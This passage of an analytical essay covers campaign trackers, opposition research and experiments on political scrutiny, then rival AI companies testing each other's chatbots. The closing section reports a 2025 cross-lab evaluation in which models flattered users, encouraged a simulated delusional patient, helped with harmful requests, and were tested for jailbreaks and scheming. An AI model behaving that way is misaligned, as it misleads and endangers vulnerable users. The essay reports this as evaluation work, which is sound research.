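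But only 6.9% of the 825 posts used YouTube. Among the posts that appeared on the site's front page or its list of members' favourites, 14.3% used YouTube and 31% asked readers for money. More posts about the race made the favourites list in late September and late October than just after the clip.

These activists had been at work for months before Allen met Sidarth. They had persuaded Webb to run by raising $40,000 and finding 240 Virginians willing to volunteer for him. Members of Daily Kos later gave him $193,248, and other online fundraising brought in about $700,000 more. They also insisted on talking about the slur when Webb's own campaign was reluctant to. Karpf suspects that without the clip, they would have found another remark of Allen's to use.

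For comparison, he used Michele Bachmann's October 2008 interview on the television programme *Hardball*. Bachmann, then a congresswoman from Minnesota, said the media should find out whether members of Congress were "pro-America or anti-America". At first she denied saying it, which was a mistake because anyone could watch the clip. Her little-known opponent, Elwyn Tinklenberg, raised more than $810,000 online in 48 hours, nearly as much as in the previous nine months. But Daily Kos had no long-standing interest in the race, and nearly everyone there had moved on within a week. Bachmann won by 46% to 43%.

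Karpf says that two cases can't establish causation. Allen's slip came in August and Bachmann's less than three weeks before the election, and this timing, rather than the bloggers, might explain the difference between the two cases. His data also come from the activists whose importance he is trying to show, and they would have posted just as much if nobody in Virginia had paid attention.

Even if he is right that the clip had a small effect, it may have cost Allen his seat. If 4,500 of Webb's voters, about one in 500 of everyone who voted, had chosen Allen instead, the race would have been a tie.

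Karpf's account probably strengthens the case for rivals as auditors. People have to keep bringing a recording up for months, and a rival already has supporters who want to do that. If a neutral group had filmed Allen, the recording might have made the front page of the Post for a day and then been forgotten.

### Why Reid let Angle speak for herself

In 2010 Harry Reid, the Senate Democratic leader, was in danger of losing his Nevada seat. The New Republic reported that his campaign quietly worked to tilt the Republican primary towards Sharron Angle, whom it had good reason to think he could beat. In April one of Reid's trackers caught Sue Lowden, a wealthy casino owner running against Angle, suggesting that people barter for health care. Jay Leno used the remark in his late-night monologue, and Lowden never recovered. Gary Maloney, a Republican researcher, told Campaigns & Elections that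 attacks over the remark were a deciding factor in the primary.

The recording was genuine, and Republicans were entitled to know what Lowden had said. But they were hearing the worst about her from Reid, who wanted them to pick somebody else because it would help him. He had no similar reason to warn them about Angle. The theory that opposed interests bring out the evidence on both sides doesn't apply here, because Reid wasn't competing in that primary.

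After Angle won the primary, Reid's campaign had to deal with voters who didn't believe her more extreme statements were real. Anyone attacking an extreme opponent has this problem, because voters find the worst quotations hardest to believe.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 5% chance that a Senate candidate would say something so extreme. If she did say it, Reid's ad will certainly quote it. If she didn't, the voter thinks there is a 20% chance that the ad will invent it or twist her words. After hearing a narrator read the quotation, the voter should put the chance that she said it at

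0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21%.

Now suppose the voter hears Angle's own voice and thinks there is only a 1% chance that somebody faked or distorted the recording. The answer becomes

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 84%.

One of Reid's staff summed up their conclusion as "We're just going to have to go straight to camera." Much of what they used had already aired on conservative talk radio, to listeners who liked it. Michael Gehrke, the former Democratic research director, noticed that campaigns that year were also putting tracking footage in their ads, though it was so grainy that media consultants would once have refused to use it.

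Reid's approach worked because voters trusted recordings. Convincing fake audio would raise the 1% in the example. If it rose to 20%, Angle's voice would be no more persuasive than the narrator's.

### Good research that made no difference

Gehrke thought Reid's race was an exception. He told Campaigns & Elections that he could think of half a dozen campaigns in 2010 that had been excited about their research but found it made little difference once they used it.

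In Connecticut, Richard Blumenthal had misrepresented his military service, and his Republican opponent, Linda McMahon, had the footage and plenty of money to show it. Blumenthal won easily. The researchers offered several explanations: her campaign had used the story too early, had nothing to follow it with, and had publicly taken credit for it. In Illinois, Mark Kirk also won after exaggerating his military record. Lists of famous clips tend to leave out cases like these and include candidates who lost, such as Allen, Lowden, Angle and Braley.

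Some research did hurt candidates. Maloney thought Meg Whitman, the Republican candidate for governor of California, never recovered from the news that she had employed an illegal immigrant as a maid for almost a decade. Whitman's campaign said a nurses' union had arranged for the story to come out. Maloney also thought research had helped Democrats keep the Senate that year.

All four researchers made their living from this work, so their doubts about it are more convincing than their praise. Tracy Sefl, a Democratic strategist, agreed with Gehrke that a campaign could spend all its time feeding stories to political websites that many voters never see.

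### How much voters punish a change of position

Experiments can separate the effect of a flip-flop from everything else in a campaign. Michael Tomz of Stanford and Robert Van Houweling of Berkeley found that voters tend to punish politicians who change their positions, according to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*. Voters consider a candidate's past position as well as the current one.

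*When is Changing Policy Positions Costly for Politicians?* (Doherty, Dowling and Miller, 2016) examined when voters punish politicians most for switching positions. Participants read about Mark Jones, an invented state representative who wanted a seat in Congress. Some read that he had switched sides on abortion last year, some that he had done so 20 years ago, and some read nothing about a switch. They then rated Jones from 1 to 7 on his job performance, how they felt about him as a person, and how likely they were to vote for him. They also said whether he was honest enough for Congress and would make tough decisions well. A second experiment varied the issue, so that Jones might have switched on abortion, the retirement age, nuclear power or sending troops to fight Islamic State.

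Switching positions long ago hurt Jones less than switching recently, and the damage varied by issue. People also preferred a candidate who had switched to their view over one who had stuck to a view they disliked. This preference was clear for abortion and sending troops (p < 0.01 for both), borderline for nuclear power (p = 0.054), and not statistically significant for the retirement age (p = 0.277).

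But a politician has to add up everyone's reactions. Doherty and colleagues estimated that switching positions on abortion would lower Jones's score on their combined scale by 0.229 units if the public were evenly split on the issue. If 40% strongly supported his new position, 40% only somewhat opposed it and 20% didn't care, the estimated drop was roughly zero.

Marsh's switch on the fuel tax shows why she might need a large majority on her side. Suppose there are 100 voters. Those who like her new position rate her 10 points higher for it, those who dislike it rate her 10 points lower, and all 100 take off 4 points because she changed. If the voters split evenly, the reactions to the policy cancel out and her average rating falls by 4 points. She breaks even only when 70 of them like the new position, because the net gain from the policy (70 × 10 − 30 × 10 = 400 points) then equals what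 she loses for changing (100 × 4 = 400 points).

An opponent who exposes Marsh's old vote is therefore taking a risk. His ad also gives voters who want the tax abolished a reason to like her.

The critic's identity may also matter. Gooch (2022), in *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and Backfire*, ran an online survey experiment about a candidate for the House of Representatives who changed position on immigration. The change lowered his favourability and made him seem less competent. But Gooch wrote in *While the public punishes politicians who flip flop*, a summary for the London School of Economics, that the candidate lost less support when the media or another unelected group also criticised him. If this result holds elsewhere, it weakens the case that neutral critics will be more effective than rivals.

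The penalty also appears outside the United States. Meijers (2023), in *Way She Moves*, tested how 6,957 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, reacted to changes of position. They judged frequent changes negatively, and on most measures they were no harder on women than on men.

Voters may not gain from punishing every change of position. *Strategic Flip-Flopping in Political Competition*, a theoretical paper forthcoming in the International Economic Review, treats repositioning as candidates' response to news about what voters want. If the penalty for changing position is large enough, candidates start further from the centre and hope the news will favour them, letting them win without moving.

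These experiments concern politicians who change position. Marsh promised growers one thing on ethanol and told donors the opposite two days later, so the growers can't believe she has come round to their view. Voters may well punish a candidate more for telling two audiences opposite things than for a flip-flop, but that is a guess, and these experiments can't confirm it.

### How little one advertisement does

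Experimenters tell every participant about the flip-flop, but voters in a campaign usually have to learn about it from a news story or an ad, and most ads have very little effect.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they recruited 1,000 or 2,000 Americans and randomly assigned them to watch new campaign ads or, for comparison, a car insurance ad. Participants then rated the candidate on a five-point scale and said how they planned to vote. In total, the experiments included about 34,000 people and tested 49 political ads.

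On average, an ad moved the candidate's rating by 0.049 points in the direction its makers wanted. That is about the same as five viewers in 100 changing their rating by one point and the rest not changing theirs. The effect on voting was 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 2.1 points, including zero.

Attack ads did about as well as ads that praised a candidate, and it made little difference whether a campaign or an outside group paid for them. Even the largest effect was modest. The original article mentions a gain of more than half a point on the five-point scale, but *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects the largest figure to 0.432. With 59 experiments, a few results that size will turn up by luck.

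The ads included "Mirrors", in which Hillary Clinton's campaign played recordings of Donald Trump's remarks about women. So the study covered the kind of ad trackers hope to supply footage for, though most viewers in 2016 already had firm opinions about Trump. A clip of a state senate candidate hardly anyone has heard of might influence viewers much more.

Other studies also find small effects. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured real votes instead of stated intentions. They randomly chose where to show online ads, which appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found little effect on the Democratic share of the vote. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues analysed 146 experiments that campaigns commissioned in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. They found that some ads worked better than others by small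 but meaningful amounts, which gives a campaign a reason to test several clips before paying to broadcast one.

An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* criticises research on online campaigns for focusing on averages, and cites a large field experiment that found no overall effect but clear differences between groups. The paper is about turnout, but its argument might also apply to a clip aimed at one audience, such as Mitt Romney's "free deal" remark in Spanish-language ads.

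Tracking groups concentrate on close races, where small effects matter. If an ad does shift 0.7% of the vote, that is more than enough to decide an election like Allen's, provided enough voters see it and remember it until polling day. A shift that small would not change the result of most races.

### A contradiction that journalists found

Journalists found the clearest recent example of telling different audiences different things, and it involved super PACs rather than candidates. Koltai's (2026) analysis for the investigative news organisation Bellingcat, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, covered more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad told voters in Utah they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's political movement. Another praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior".

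Neither the McAdams ad nor the Gober ad mentioned AI, but the money for both came from Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes regulations it says would constrain AI innovation. Its funders include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It had given $20 million each to Think Big, which advertises to Democrats, and American Mission, which advertises to Republicans.

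Each ad may be accurate about its candidate, but their appeals contradict each other. One presents fighting MAGA as a reason to trust a politician, and the other presents belonging to it as a reason to elect him. A donor who cares only about AI policy can sensibly support both men, but a voter who saw both ads would learn that the donor's stance on MAGA was insincere in each.

Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safety rules, has received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic and has an obvious interest in embarrassing its rival, Leading the Future. But Koltai found that Public First Action was doing the same thing. It funds one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans, and their ads sounded friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which voters they targeted. If Public First Action had attacked Leading the Future over this, it would have invited the same attack in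 return.

The parties had mixed motives as well. A Republican competing with Gober for a nomination would have been eager to tell MAGA voters what else his backers were paying for. In a general election, though, a Democratic group such as American Bridge would also have embarrassed McAdams by exposing the network, and a Republican group such as America Rising would also have embarrassed Gober.

Finding it didn't require a tracker. The ads were in Google's public archive of political advertising, and the super PACs had reported the payments to the Federal Election Commission. Somebody just had to compare ads for candidates in different parties and states, then look up who had paid for them. Bellingcat, like any news organisation, isn't quite an independent auditor, but it had no candidate to protect and could report on both networks. Its article came out on 2 November, the day before the election,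 too late for anyone who had voted early.

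## How candidates change when they know they are recorded

Tracking can affect what candidates say even if no recording makes the news. If Ellen Marsh expects a camera at both the corn growers' meeting and the donors' dinner, she may decide not to make opposite promises about ethanol. This could be one reason such contradictions are rare among the famous recordings. But she can also protect herself without becoming more consistent, by keeping cameras out of the dinner or saying something so vague that nobody can hold her to it.

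Some invented numbers show how these choices compare. Suppose Marsh gains 12 points of support by making opposite promises, 6 from each audience, but loses 20 if both recordings come out. If she promises both audiences that she will keep the subsidy, she gains 6 points with the growers and loses 3 with the donors, for a net gain of 3. If she tells both that she will "listen to farmers and taxpayers," she gains 2 points with each, or 4 in total.

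If *p* is the chance that both recordings come out, opposite promises earn Marsh 12 − 20*p* points on average. This is less than the 4 points she gets from vague answers once *p* is above 40%. Trackers who cover enough events will therefore stop her from contradicting herself, but she will become vague rather than consistent. Consistency is her best choice only if vague answers earn her less than 3 points, perhaps because both audiences insist on a straight answer.

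Now suppose she can ban cameras from the dinner, which loses her 1 point in bad publicity but cuts the risk of exposure to 10%. Opposite promises are then worth 12 − 2 − 1 = 9 points, so she will ban the cameras and keep making the promises.

National Review's *Tracking Candidates* credited trackers with making campaigns more disciplined and with opening up House and Senate races more than ever before. For Marsh, discipline in front of the cameras could mean working out a position and keeping to it, or just repeating a few safe sentences.

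### Keeping the camera out

Candidates most often avoid trackers by making events hard to find and hard to enter. In Arizona, candidates have largely stopped listing their speaking events online, and campaign staff watch the door at private events for likely intruders, according to Arizona Agenda. At public events, candidates usually tolerate being filmed.

Some hosts record their own events and ban outside cameras. Jay Ruby, who runs events for the Democrats of Yavapai County, told two trackers that his group does this. The trackers asked him to throw them out on camera so they could show their bosses, and he did. The group presumably has a full recording of that event, but it supports the candidates and decides whether anyone else sees the footage.

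Bernie Moreno's Republican Senate campaign in Ohio went further in 2024. It admitted using anti-recording technology at its events to deter trackers. The equipment emitted ultrasound, which people can't hear but which can drown out speech on a phone's recording. A rival who quotes the candidate then has only the word of people who were in the room. The campaign takes a risk too, because it can't disprove a false quotation unless it keeps a clean recording from its own microphones.

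Physical confrontation works less well. In 2017 an American Bridge tracker trespassed at a private country club to record Scott Wagner, a Pennsylvania state senator who was running for governor. Wagner said, "You're about to see your senator in action," grabbed the tracker's camera equipment and smacked a phone that was near his face. This gave the tracker far more useful footage than a speech at the club would have. The state attorney general's office declined to prosecute either man.

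Closing events hinders rivals most when they are looking for contradictions between what a candidate tells different audiences, because they need a recording from each event and donor dinners are the easiest to close.

### Welcoming the tracker

Other candidates deliberately let trackers in. The New Republic reported that Rick Perry gave his tracker a press pass during the 2012 presidential race. When Jack Ciattarelli ran for governor of New Jersey as the Republican candidate in 2021, he often acknowledged a tracker from Governor Phil Murphy's campaign at his town halls. He sometimes introduced the man by name, and joked that the tracker's presence was a sign of transparency.

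Some candidates became friendly with their trackers. Richard Carmona, a doctor who ran for the Senate in Arizona in 2012, examined a bump on a tracker's leg. The day before Tim Pawlenty dropped out of the 2012 presidential race, he posed for a photograph with William Schoell, who had followed him around Iowa for American Bridge. "In case we never see each other again," Pawlenty told him. They met again that December, when Schoell was still filming and Pawlenty was campaigning for Mitt Romney.

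Ed Rendell's tracker, Phil Press, filmed him asleep at an event in 2002. Four years later, the re-election campaign paid Press to train a team to follow Rendell's opponent.

A candidate loses little by welcoming a tracker to a public town hall, since the tracker could probably get in anyway, and the welcome makes the candidate look as if he has nothing to hide. It may also do some good, because a candidate who has just introduced the tracker is unlikely to forget the camera. But voters can't infer from the welcome that he says the same things at private events. Marsh could welcome her opponent's tracker at every county fair and still keep him out of the donors' dinner.

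### When events moved online

The pandemic made it harder for candidates to control who was listening. At in-person events, supporters and staff sometimes blocked trackers' cameras with their hands, bodies or campaign signs. Morning Consult reported that at online events, trackers got well-lit video of candidates speaking straight into the camera, and saved money on petrol and hotels. Sarah Dolan of America Rising said nobody could claim "the mic was muddled". She also said her group had tracked more events in April 2020, and again in May, than in any earlier month.

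Campaigns responded by checking who had signed up for online events. They looked for suspicious accounts and phone numbers with the Washington area code, 202. One Democratic Senate campaign turned away a Republican tracker who had registered with a work email address. Some trackers created email accounts for invented people. Both big tracking groups said campaigns seldom removed their trackers from the events.

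In one Arizona legislative race that year, trackers joined the Democrats' Zoom meetings under their own phone numbers and addresses, which let the Democrats trace them to the rival campaign. The trackers asked leading questions, such as whether they could count on a candidate to defund the police. Heavily edited clips of the meetings then appeared on a website with ominous music.

A candidate who can't tell whether a tracker is listening has a good reason not to tailor her promises to the audience. In the ethanol example, moving the donors' dinner to Zoom might raise *p* from 10% back above 40%. But campaigning from home also gave candidates some protection, because America Rising could no longer surprise them with questions on the way to their cars. Trackers therefore recorded more of what candidates had planned to say, and probably less of what they said when caught unprepared.

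### Investigating your own candidate

A campaign can also prepare for trackers through self-research, which means researching its own candidate before the rival does. The researchers collect her votes, speeches, lawsuits, tax records and old social media posts, look for conflicts between them, and write down the attacks they would make if she were the opponent. The campaign then decides how to answer each attack and whether to disclose anything first.

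Marsh's researchers would soon find her 2019 vote to raise the fuel tax. She could then explain why she had changed her mind in her first speech on the subject, rather than in October with an attack ad already running. The researchers could also list everything she has said about ethanol, so that she doesn't contradict herself by accident. American Bridge has put its research books on some Republican candidates online, so those candidates can skip some of this work and read much of the case against them for free.

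Self-research is most useful for fixing inconsistencies the candidate has forgotten. It does little about deliberate ones, because Marsh already knows what she promised the donors on Thursday. She may not tell her staff, and if they find out, they may advise her to keep cameras away from donors rather than to keep her promises.

Parties can also monitor their own politicians. In November 2026 The Washington Sun reported that a staffer for Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House of Representatives, had built an AI program called Caucus Pulse, largely with Anthropic's Claude. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) summarised the findings. The staffer paid the social network X for posts from hundreds of accounts, mostly those of House members and journalists. The code showed that the program had processed 114,647 posts in about six weeks. It tracked the party's factions, flagged racist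 attacks on Jeffries, logged which Democrats defended him and drafted one-liners for him to use against Republicans.

Jeffries' office said that he hadn't known about the program and had never used its material. His spokesperson, Christie Stephenson, called it a "short-lived experiment" that a staffer had carried out in a personal capacity and without official resources. However, according to Truthout's *Jeffries Staffer Created AI Program to Monitor Communications of Democratic Caucus Members*, the program described its user as a "research analyst in the House Democratic Leader's research and writing shop". That suggests the staffer designed it with the job in mind, but it doesn't show that Jeffries knew.

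The program read public posts, which any office may do. Jason Goldman, a former chief digital officer in the Obama White House, said that collecting clips is an established job in political communications. These reports give no indication that Caucus Pulse looked for members who contradicted themselves. A list of who defended the leader is more useful for checking loyalty than for finding contradictions, though there is no evidence that anyone used it to check loyalty.

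### A warning to American legislators

We can't learn from these cases how candidates would have spoken without trackers, but experiments allow that kind of comparison, at least for other kinds of exposure. In *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) tested whether politicians become more accurate when reminded that a false claim could hurt them.

In 2012, researchers randomly divided 1,169 state legislators from nine states into three groups of about 390. One group got three letters between August and October warning that a bad rating from a fact-checker could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. The letters mentioned that PolitiFact had an affiliate in their state and included two examples of its worst rating, "Pants on Fire". The second group got letters saying only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements. The third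 group got no letters.

The legislators who were warned seem to have noticed the warning. Both sets of letters included a postcard to sign and return, which 34% of legislators who got the neutral letter sent back, compared with 21% of those who got the warning. Nyhan and Reifler suspected that the warning had annoyed people.

They then counted the legislators who, before election day, got a PolitiFact rating of "half true" or worse or had a claim questioned in the media. These included 5 of the warned legislators (1.3%) and 22 of the rest (2.8%). Legislators who got the neutral letter did no better than those who got no letter, so the threat seems to have mattered, rather than the knowledge that somebody was studying them.

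The fall of more than half is large, but it rests on very few people. At the rate for legislators who weren't warned, about 11 of those warned would have got into trouble, so the letters may have prevented about six cases. The p-value of 0.028 comes from a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that a warning can only help. A two-sided test would roughly double it to 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

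Nyhan and Reifler found no sign that the warned legislators simply spoke less. There were no significant differences between them and the other legislators in how often PolitiFact rated them, how many news articles mentioned them or how many pages their websites had. But a footnote acknowledges that the warned legislators might have made fewer specific factual claims, which the study didn't test. A legislator could talk just as much but replace "I cut your taxes by $400" with "I have always fought for lower taxes", which is too vague to fact-check. So the experiment suggests that warned politicians make fewer claims that get them into trouble, but it doesn't show whether they replace those claims with accurate ones or vague ones.

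The penalty described in the letters seems to be real. *The Reputational Penalty* (2025) reported three studies of fact-checks about abortion, a subject on which people seldom change their minds. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate and lowered their opinion of the politicians who had spread the false claims.

### A public scorecard in Vietnam

*The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) found a less encouraging response in Vietnam, where the Communist Party is the only legal party. Delegates to the National Assembly can question government ministers at its twice-yearly sessions. These questions can embarrass a minister in public, and about 70% of delegates never ask one. Delegates also give speeches about the details of draft laws, which is much safer.

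In 2010 the researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to create web pages for 144 randomly chosen delegates. Each page had the delegate's background, speeches and a scorecard that was updated daily during the session. The scorecard showed how many questions the delegate had asked, how many of them criticised the government and how the delegate compared with others. The other 318 delegates in the experiment got no page.

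On average, the pages made no significant difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical the questions were. But delegates from provinces with more internet subscribers, where more constituents could read the pages, did react. In the fullest version of the analysis, the effect of a page on the number of questions a delegate asked, compared with the previous session, was

0.271 − 0.179 × (internet subscriptions per 100 residents).

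In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about 8 subscriptions per 100 residents, this comes to 0.271 − 1.432 = −1.16, or about one fewer question. The share of a delegate's questions that criticised the government also fell by about 12 percentage points. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.6 more speeches on draft laws for a delegate with a page in those cities. These delegates were still working, but they had moved from questions that might embarrass a minister to comments that probably wouldn't.

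*Sunshine works*, a World Bank paper by Anderson (2013), argued that the same results support a more favorable view of transparency. The formula gives a positive effect wherever there are fewer than about 1.5 internet subscriptions per 100 residents. Anderson calculated that the results predict a positive effect, though not a statistically significant one, under the conditions in which more than 80% of delegates worked. He also noted that delegates from provinces with more internet access tended to be more critical in general, and that the delegates with pages had differed from the others before the experiment began.

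This objection is strong against any claim that the pages silenced the assembly as a whole, but weaker against the finding for the big cities, where the estimated drop was large. The big-city finding still calls for some caution, because the researchers chose the delegates at random but not the provinces' internet access. Hanoi differs from a farming province in many other ways, and Malesky and colleagues controlled for some of them but called this part of the analysis more speculative.

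The delegates had some reason to be careful. Those with pages were 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011, mainly because the authorities either declined to renominate them or put them in districts that were harder to win. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages.

### Why the experiments point in different directions

Politicians in both countries seem to have avoided whatever could end their careers. An American legislator who makes a false claim risks losing votes, so after a warning he has reason to be accurate, or at least hard to fault. A Vietnamese delegate needs party leaders to nominate him, and they don't want the public to hear him attack a minister, so he has reason to keep his criticism to himself.

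The experiments also measured different things. Nyhan and Reifler threatened a penalty only for inaccuracy, and counted how often people accused legislators of it. The Vietnamese pages showed almost everything a delegate did in the session, and the researchers counted questions and criticism. A politician could easily respond to scrutiny by making fewer false claims and also asking fewer awkward questions.

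Marsh's situation looks much more like the American one. She needs votes, and a free press can report what she says. Trackers may even give a stronger warning than the letters did, since she sees one at the back of the room every week. But Nyhan and Reifler chose to study state legislators partly because legislators get little coverage and have little money for advertising, so one bad story hurts them more. Their result may apply best to the state legislative races that trackers have begun to cover. A Senate candidate with millions to spend on ads might be less affected by a tracker.

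Tracking also punishes a much wider range of statements than fact-checking does. If Marsh tells growers, accurately, that the ethanol subsidy costs more than it is worth, PolitiFact has no reason to mark her down, but her opponent will put the clip in an ad, even if she has said the same thing for ten years. This makes her closer to the delegate from Hanoi, because she is safest saying nothing that powerful people, in her case the voters, don't want to hear.

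A better test would compare transcripts from similar candidates, some with trackers and some without, and count the contradictions and specific promises in each. If tracked candidates contradicted themselves less but made as many specific promises, tracking would be making them more consistent. If they also made fewer specific promises, at least part of the improvement would come from vagueness. American Bridge's archive isn't enough for this test, because it contains only candidates who were already being recorded. Researchers would also need recordings of candidates who didn't expect a rival to hear them, and groups like the Yavapai Democrats, who film their own events, may be among the few that have any.

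## Rival AI companies as testers of each other's models

A chatbot is easier to experiment on than a Senate campaign, which researchers can't run twice, once with trackers and once without. A tester can open a new conversation, pose as somebody else and ask the same question again. In an afternoon, a company could collect evidence of what a rival's chatbot tells users who say they are union organisers or restaurant owners about the minimum wage.

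### Questioning a model and filming a candidate

| Step | Checking a candidate | Checking an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | The tracker must find the event and be there when the candidate speaks | The tester can ask at any hour, unless the company closes the account |
| Subject | The candidate usually chooses it | The tester chooses it and can repeat the question word for word |
| Audience | Real growers and real donors | Users whom the tester invents |
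| Record | One speech, which other people may also have filmed | As many answers as the tester will pay for, with some variation between them |
| Confirmation | Other people watch the full tape | Other people ask again, if the company still offers that version |

Testers can repeat a question word for word, which saves them most of the work of matching comparable statements that takes campaign researchers weeks. The main weakness is that the users are invented. Ellen Marsh was filmed talking to real corn growers, while a test transcript records what a chatbot told somebody pretending to own a restaurant. Real restaurant owners seldom state their occupation in the first line. They mention a supplier or a staff rota, and they come back the following week to a chatbot that may remember them. Rival companies don't have records of those conversations, though the chatbot's maker may.

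The tester also has to pick a question that should get the same answer whoever asks it. If a restaurant owner asks how a higher minimum wage would affect her, a good answer will mention menu prices, while a good answer to an organiser will mention pay. Neither answer contradicts the other. "Should the state raise its minimum wage to $15?" is a better test, provided the tester changes only the sentence that says who is asking.

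Companies also update their models, sometimes without much notice. Suppose a tester collects the organiser's answers on Monday and the owner's on Thursday, and the company changes the model on Wednesday. The tester may then mistake a change in the model's position over time for a difference in what it tells each user. To avoid this, the tester should alternate between the two users and record which version gave each answer.

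### Why two screenshots prove little

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so one user can ask the same question twice and get different answers. Suppose a model backs the $15 minimum wage in 55% of its answers, whoever asks. The chance that two answers disagree is

0.55 × 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.55 = 49.5%.

A pair of contradictory screenshots is therefore about as surprising as a coin landing heads, even if the model treats everybody alike.

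A rival would want the organiser's screenshot to support the policy and the owner's to oppose it. A model that treats everybody alike, backing the policy in 55% of answers, will produce that pair 0.55 × 0.45 = 25% of the time. A model that leans towards its audience, backing the policy in 62% of answers to organisers and 48% of answers to owners, will produce it 0.62 × 0.52 = 32% of the time. These chances are so close that the pair is very weak evidence of bias. A rival can also keep trying, and in ten attempts it has a 94% chance of getting at least one such pair from the unbiased model.

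Larger samples solve much of this problem. Suppose the tester collects 200 answers for each user, and the model backs the policy in 124 of the organiser's (62%) and 96 of the owner's (48%). Across all 400 answers the rate is 55%. The standard error, which measures how far apart chance alone would typically push the two rates, is

√(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.050.

The gap of 0.14 is about 2.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 200 tests, so the tester has a reasonable case.

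The case is weaker if the minimum wage question was one of 100. At the usual 5% significance level, a rival who tests 100 questions on a model that treats everybody alike should expect five false alarms. If the rival publishes only those five, readers will see what looks like a pattern. Charles Homans had the same difficulty with the unseen part of American Bridge's tape.

One remedy is to ask the flagged questions again and count only the new answers. Of five false alarms, about 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 would be flagged again. Another is to set a stricter threshold for each question by dividing the 5% level by 100, which requires a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. The minimum wage result would miss that threshold with 200 answers per user, but the same percentages from 400 answers per user would give a gap of 4.0 standard errors. Testing 100 questions this way would take 100 × 2 × 400 = 80,000 answers,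 which a large AI company can easily afford.

The statistical claim is also better evidence than the screenshot, which anyone can fake. Asking the model the same question again can't expose a fake, because the model might well have given that answer once. But if a rival says that a model gives 62% to one user and 48% to the other, anybody with access to the same version can check the claim.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

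In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models, including tests for sycophancy.

A version of Claude with its usual refusals removed played the users. The scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 messages and another 250 of 80 messages. Claude also graded the transcripts, which did not show which model was being tested unless the model named itself.

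Every model except OpenAI's o3 had some problem with sycophancy. Usually this meant excessive agreement and praise, but some models also encouraged simulated users who seemed delusional. A model would typically push back at first and suggest getting help, then start encouraging the user's beliefs after a few more messages. This was especially common in Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but even o3 did it in one conversation, with a simulated cancer patient who believed her oncologist was poisoning her. After an instruction to emphasise empathy, o3 accepted her story and advised her on collecting evidence.

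These tests checked for flattery within a single conversation. They didn't compare each model's answers when different kinds of users asked the same political question, so they don't show whether any of the models behaves like Marsh with her growers and donors.

Anthropic's researchers judged their competitor's o3 to be at least as well aligned as their own best models. They were harsher about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users with harmful requests. They were less clear about o4-mini. In their summary, they rate both it and o3 as at least equal to Claude overall, but later they group o4-mini with the models that did worse on many measures.

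The set-up also put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran them in a text-only system it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of transcripts. Bowman and colleagues didn't think this had much effect on the sycophancy results, but it was one of several reasons they avoided precise rankings. They also tested the models through an API, a connection for programmers, so their results don't necessarily apply to ChatGPT, which can have extra instructions and filters.

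OpenAI (2025) tested Claude on four other things:

- **Following the right instructions.** When a user's request conflicted with the standing instructions, Claude did best of all, slightly ahead of o3.
- **Resisting jailbreaks**, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini.
- **Avoiding invented facts.** Claude declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and made up more.
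- **Scheming.** OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates.

OpenAI's method may have helped Claude on the first of these, whereas campaign researchers seldom make mistakes that help an opponent. OpenAI tested Claude with prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, and Claude's weak points might be elsewhere.

The exercise was much friendlier than opposition research. Both companies agreed to it, relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test properly, and exchanged results before publishing. The exchange probably made the findings more accurate, because each side could point out misunderstandings, but it also meant that neither could surprise the other. The results dated quickly because OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month.

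OpenAI wrote that it was critical for AI labs to "continue to hold each other accountable". Its co-founder Wojciech Zaremba called for labs to safety-test their rivals' models, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But Bowman and colleagues expected such close coordination to be a small part of their work, because it takes a lot of organising and each company knows its competitors' models less well than its own. They thought releasing the tests for anyone to use might work better on a large scale.

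### Anthropic's political test

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a political test Anthropic released that November. Anthropic sent models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approached the same subject from opposing sides, such as Democratic and Republican healthcare policy. A model was rated even-handed if it gave both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence. It would score badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

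Some of the models had a system prompt, meaning standing instructions given to the model before the conversation starts. Anthropic used other companies' prompts where they were public.

| Model | Company | System prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Its own | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | Its own | 95% |
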